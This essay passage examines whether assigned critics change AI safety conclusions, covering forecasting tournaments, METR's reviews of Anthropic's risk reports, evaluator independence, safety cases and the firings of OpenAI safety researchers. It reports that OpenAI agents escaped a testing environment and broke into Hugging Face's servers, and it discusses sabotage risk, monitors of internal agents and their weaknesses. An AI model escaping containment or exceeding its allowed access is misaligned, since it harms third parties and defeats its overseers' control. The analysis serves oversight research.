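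These explanations are compatible, and the evidence is most direct for selection and the influence of outside events. The project therefore gives good reason to doubt that eight weeks of discussion can reconcile committed opponents. No newcomers to the regulator's staff took part, so the results give little reason to doubt that the same exercise could help them.

### Who has been right so far

A commenter on the institute's summary drew a harsher conclusion, writing that when an argument fails to persuade smart people with a good record of prediction, that is a strong sign the argument is not good enough. The commenter added that superforecasters have little to lose by admitting that the risk is higher, whereas safety researchers who admitted it is lower would have to give up the belief that their work is among the most important in history.

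The argument depends on a good record on ordinary questions carrying over to AI. Most of the evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions about world politics that are settled within two years. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'.

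In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by then. Participants had underestimated AI progress, and their accuracy was not linked to how much long-run risk they saw, so the scores don't show which side to trust about 2100. The 38 questions, only some of them about AI, might also be too few to reveal a modest link. AI's faster-than-expected progress supports the worriers on only one point, since the sceptics' other arguments concern what AI would want and how people would respond.

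The two groups in 2023 hardly differed on whether very capable AI will arrive this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But their estimates of the chance that such AI would be fatal differed more than a hundredfold.

### One evening at Harvard

An audience that heard mainly one side moved more in an hour than the sceptics did in eight weeks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. He was also one of the five safety researchers in the crux that the sceptics ignored. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard,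 then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

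| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern supports the idea that familiarity explains much of the stubbornness in the 2023 project, whose participants all knew a great deal by the end. The last row is based on ten people, two of whom changed their answers, so it cannot show that experts become less worried.

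The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and the increase was largest among those who had known little beforehand. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates tended to grow more confident, and interpret this as a sign that they had gained clarity. But a persuasive talk would have the same effect even if its conclusion were false. In Schwardmann and colleagues' study, debaters came to believe whichever side they had been randomly assigned.

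The event had no comparison group, nobody surveyed attendees again weeks later, and the speaker and the moderator analysed the results. Attendees may have felt some pressure to agree, although the survey was anonymous. They were also far from typical, with a median estimate beforehand of around 50%. The median was 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that used similar wording but left out the condition about unimpeded companies.

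Nobody at Harvard had to state the other side's case, and the person who raised the objections did so on behalf of others, so the comparison cannot show whether restating slows people down. The Harvard audience changed its views more than the forecasters did, after hearing less, and there is no reason to think the audience knew more about the future. How much people change their minds is therefore a poor measure of an exercise's value.

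### Disputes that data can settle

The 2023 project borrowed its method, adversarial collaboration, from science. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues define it as scientists with opposing views jointly designing decisive tests. Each side first shows that it can describe the other's view fairly, often with a neutral umpire overseeing. Both then agree in advance which results would change their views.

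In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers mediating, and reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people and kept rising with income for the rest.

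In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and about 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group had learned when each side's idea holds. These are the participants' own accounts, but they suggest that the usual gain is a more precise theory rather than a change of mind.

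The 2023 forecasters did the first half of this method. They described each other's views and agreed on questions that would matter, but no experiment could answer those questions before the project ended. The company and the regulator are better placed because they can watch testers try to break into the copied network in February. They would have to write down their estimates for both results before the test. Otherwise, the company could afterwards dismiss a successful break-in as a fluke, and the regulator could dismiss a failed one because the test was too easy.

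## Do AI companies change their safety conclusions when someone is assigned to attack them?

In the invented example, the company's safety team writes the argument for a March release and the regulator disputes it. A company can also appoint its own critic, as Anthropic has done several times since 2025 for its reports on the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe. It has published enough of the exchanges to show what the critics saw, what they disputed and what happened afterwards.

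### The first reviews at Anthropic

Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, which began work in January 2024 under Evan Hubinger, looks for ways the company's methods for aligning and testing its models could fail. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. According to the report, the company wanted practice for duties that its safety policy might impose later. Anthropic released the team's review with the report, along with one by METR. After several rounds of revision, both reviewers accepted the rating but criticised parts of the argument and the evidence.

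An employee can ask the colleague who ran a test what went wrong, but she works for the company whose conclusion she is attacking. METR, an outside reviewer, had to rely on what Anthropic provided. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the full and redacted drafts, so METR could see what the redactions would hide from the public.

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed it twice. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the 11 February version, METR found the evidence generally clear but identified places that needed more analysis. Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed the version it received on 3 March. METR published both reviews with an appendix on how they differ.

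METR was harsher in May about Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by taking over AI development. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. It doubted a staff survey because its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also wrote that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The review did not apply to Anthropic's newer and more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

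### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August 2026, did estimate the speed-up. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it because its models had outgrown its best tests.

The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more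 informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate for 1.97, but "less than two" may well lead readers to imagine a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

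In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR published its own estimate on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small news site, gives the main figures. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for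 about 80% of the speed-up.

Anthropic's public statement that the factor was below two may therefore have been correct. METR's strongest criticism is of the wording, because the public version left out how close to two the company thought the factor was.

Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, in line with its objection in May. Cotra finds the figure less implausible. Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one input to better models, so doubling the overall pace could take a tenfold gain in labour.

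The investigation also changed the critics' minds. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, the finding deserves extra weight because the evaluators were not just confirming what they already believed. It also fits the experiment with couples, in which asking worked better than imagining.

Anthropic then changed its own conclusion. In a securities filing in the first week of November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall pace, not on what it had observed in current models.

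### What would have happened without the critic

Nobody knows what Anthropic would have announced without METR's involvement. The first filing appeared just before METR published, which suggests that the company was already changing its position. But METR had been talking to Anthropic's staff since August, and the company had to read METR's text to redact it, so the criticism could have had an effect long before publication. Anthropic also had newer models by then, and results from those models alone could have changed its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which is consistent with any of these explanations.

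The revised report on Opus 4.6 raises the same difficulty, because authors also revise drafts without critics. They may also write more carefully from the start if they know that METR will read the draft, and comparing two versions would miss that effect. Published cases are also a biased sample, because a company that could not defend its conclusion would have more reason to avoid an outside review.

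Anthropic could learn more with a simple experiment. The August report rates four kinds of risk. The company could record all four ratings before any critic saw the draft, then randomly choose two for a critic to challenge. After several reports, it could check whether the challenged ratings changed more often than the others. This would not show whether the changes made the ratings more accurate.

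### Who decides what the critic may see and say

The terms for outside critics have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under restrictive terms when they reviewed another part of the August report for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. For the November assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a longer-term arrangement for METR, and OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

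| Critics | What they could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | Only Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Veto the review or redact any part of it; Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR on automated research, November 2026 | The private report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact any non-public information; METR could say whether this affected its findings |
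| Six METR staff embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what an employee sees | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication |

A company's power to veto reviews need not make the published ones less reliable. Suppose a company writes ten reports, five of them seriously flawed. Its critics object to four of the flawed reports and one sound one, and endorse the other five. If the company blocks every objection, readers still see five endorsements, one of which is wrong. But when a report has no published review, readers can't tell whether the company vetoed one or nobody commissioned one. The greater danger is that critics soften their objections to get them published. If this leads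 them to endorse two more of the flawed reports, three of the seven endorsements are wrong.

Redaction causes a different problem by keeping evidence from readers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could list what it had seen and flag where a redaction mattered, but readers have to take the rest on trust. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

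The critic's independence matters more when readers must trust the critic. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside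 banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

Two months later METR published a criticism that embarrassed Anthropic, its host, so Gyges's verdict looks too sweeping. But the same project supports the point about authority. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and model capabilities. A critic who needs the company's consent can attack only the subjects the company agrees to open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

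Some errors can't be found by reading the written argument alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build a biological weapon had not run on a large body of contractors' conversations. Anthropic hadn't noticed, and it revised one of its earlier chemical and biological weapons ratings for the worse. Someone with access to the logs might have found the problem in an afternoon, but a critic could have checked every line of the argument without learning of it.

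### Giving a safety case a formal challenger

A critic also needs a definite claim to attack. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Engineers in industries such as rail and nuclear power make such claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Each claim in it rests on evidence or on smaller claims.

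A formal challenger attaches each objection to one claim. The authors must answer the objection or record it as unresolved, and a third person decides whether the answer is good enough. The table applies this process to the fictional March release.

| Claim | Evidence | Challenger's objection | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is of little use for breaking into networks | Testers failed to break in with its help | They had two days instead of ten | Eight more days of testing |
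| Its safeguards would refuse to help anyway | They refused the testers' requests | One fails when users write in Welsh | A repair, and tests in other languages |
| Staff would notice any misuse | The company has hired a monitoring team | The team starts in May | An earlier start or a later release |

The objection about Welsh shows that a claim is false, while the one about two days shows only that the evidence is too weak, so that claim may still be true. The company can check both objections for itself.

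Objections of this kind can also show where two estimates diverge. Assume that a gang is certain to try, that an attack succeeds only if all three claims fail, and that they fail independently. If the company gives these failures chances of 20%, 20% and 50%, its estimate is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2%.

With nobody monitoring in March, the last figure becomes 100% and the estimate becomes 4%. If the Welsh problem raises the second figure to 50%, the estimate rises to 10%. If the short tests also raise the first figure to 40%, the estimate reaches the regulator's figure of 20%. The two sides could now argue about three numbers, and more testing would help settle at least two.

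Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose a stronger version, in which regulators also read a "risk case" arguing that the system is too dangerous, much as a court hears both sides. This is meant to offset the confirmation bias of people who set out to show that something is safe.

Reviewers don't always challenge the safety conclusions they are appointed to check. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had written a safety case for the aircraft, and the defence ministry had hired the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found in 2009 that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. QinetiQ had supported the safety case without reading any of the manufacturer's reports.

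METR's reviews of the sabotage reports come close to a trial of assigned opposition at an AI company, although METR was asked to assess the argument, not to oppose it. Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" risk level. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. According to the models' system card, they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers called most urgent. OpenAI ran new tests and still reached the same conclusion.

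### The cost of dissent that nobody assigned

Outside critics learn much of what matters from employees, who may suffer for talking. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated at OpenAI's request and published its findings in late August.

CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported at the start of October that three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had left OpenAI. They gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company replied the next day.

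According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said talking to METR was his job and that he was told he was fired for how he had done it. The letter says Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

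OpenAI has not said publicly which information it means, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. An employee may sincerely believe that sharing secrets served safety, and the company may still have good reason to dismiss them for it.

The effect on other staff depends on what they believe happened. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The claim comes from one party to the dispute, and nobody has measured the effect. If true, it would weaken OpenAI's assigned critics too. METR is one of the four groups that OpenAI admitted as embedded assessors a month later, and an engineer who thinks a colleague was fired for speaking frankly with METR will say less in an interview, without any redaction to show that something is missing.

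Assigned critics have found faults in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified the repairs.

### Critics that governments appoint

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but a company that appoints its own critic can usually end the appointment. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

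An audit may not challenge a company's safety conclusion, because auditors can confirm that the company ran every test it promised without asking whether the tests were hard enough. Cotra worries that talk of auditing has run ahead of the science, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control.

Governments can also submit their own AI policies to a critic. The European Commission has a Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that checks the evidence behind proposed laws. In December 2020 the board gave a negative opinion on the study behind the EU's planned AI Act. The Commission substantially revised the study, the board approved it in March 2021, and the Commission presented the Act a month later. The board judges whether the analysis supports a proposal and does not argue that the law is a mistake,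 as a devil's advocate would. But a proposal normally needs the board's approval to go ahead, and METR has no such power at Anthropic.
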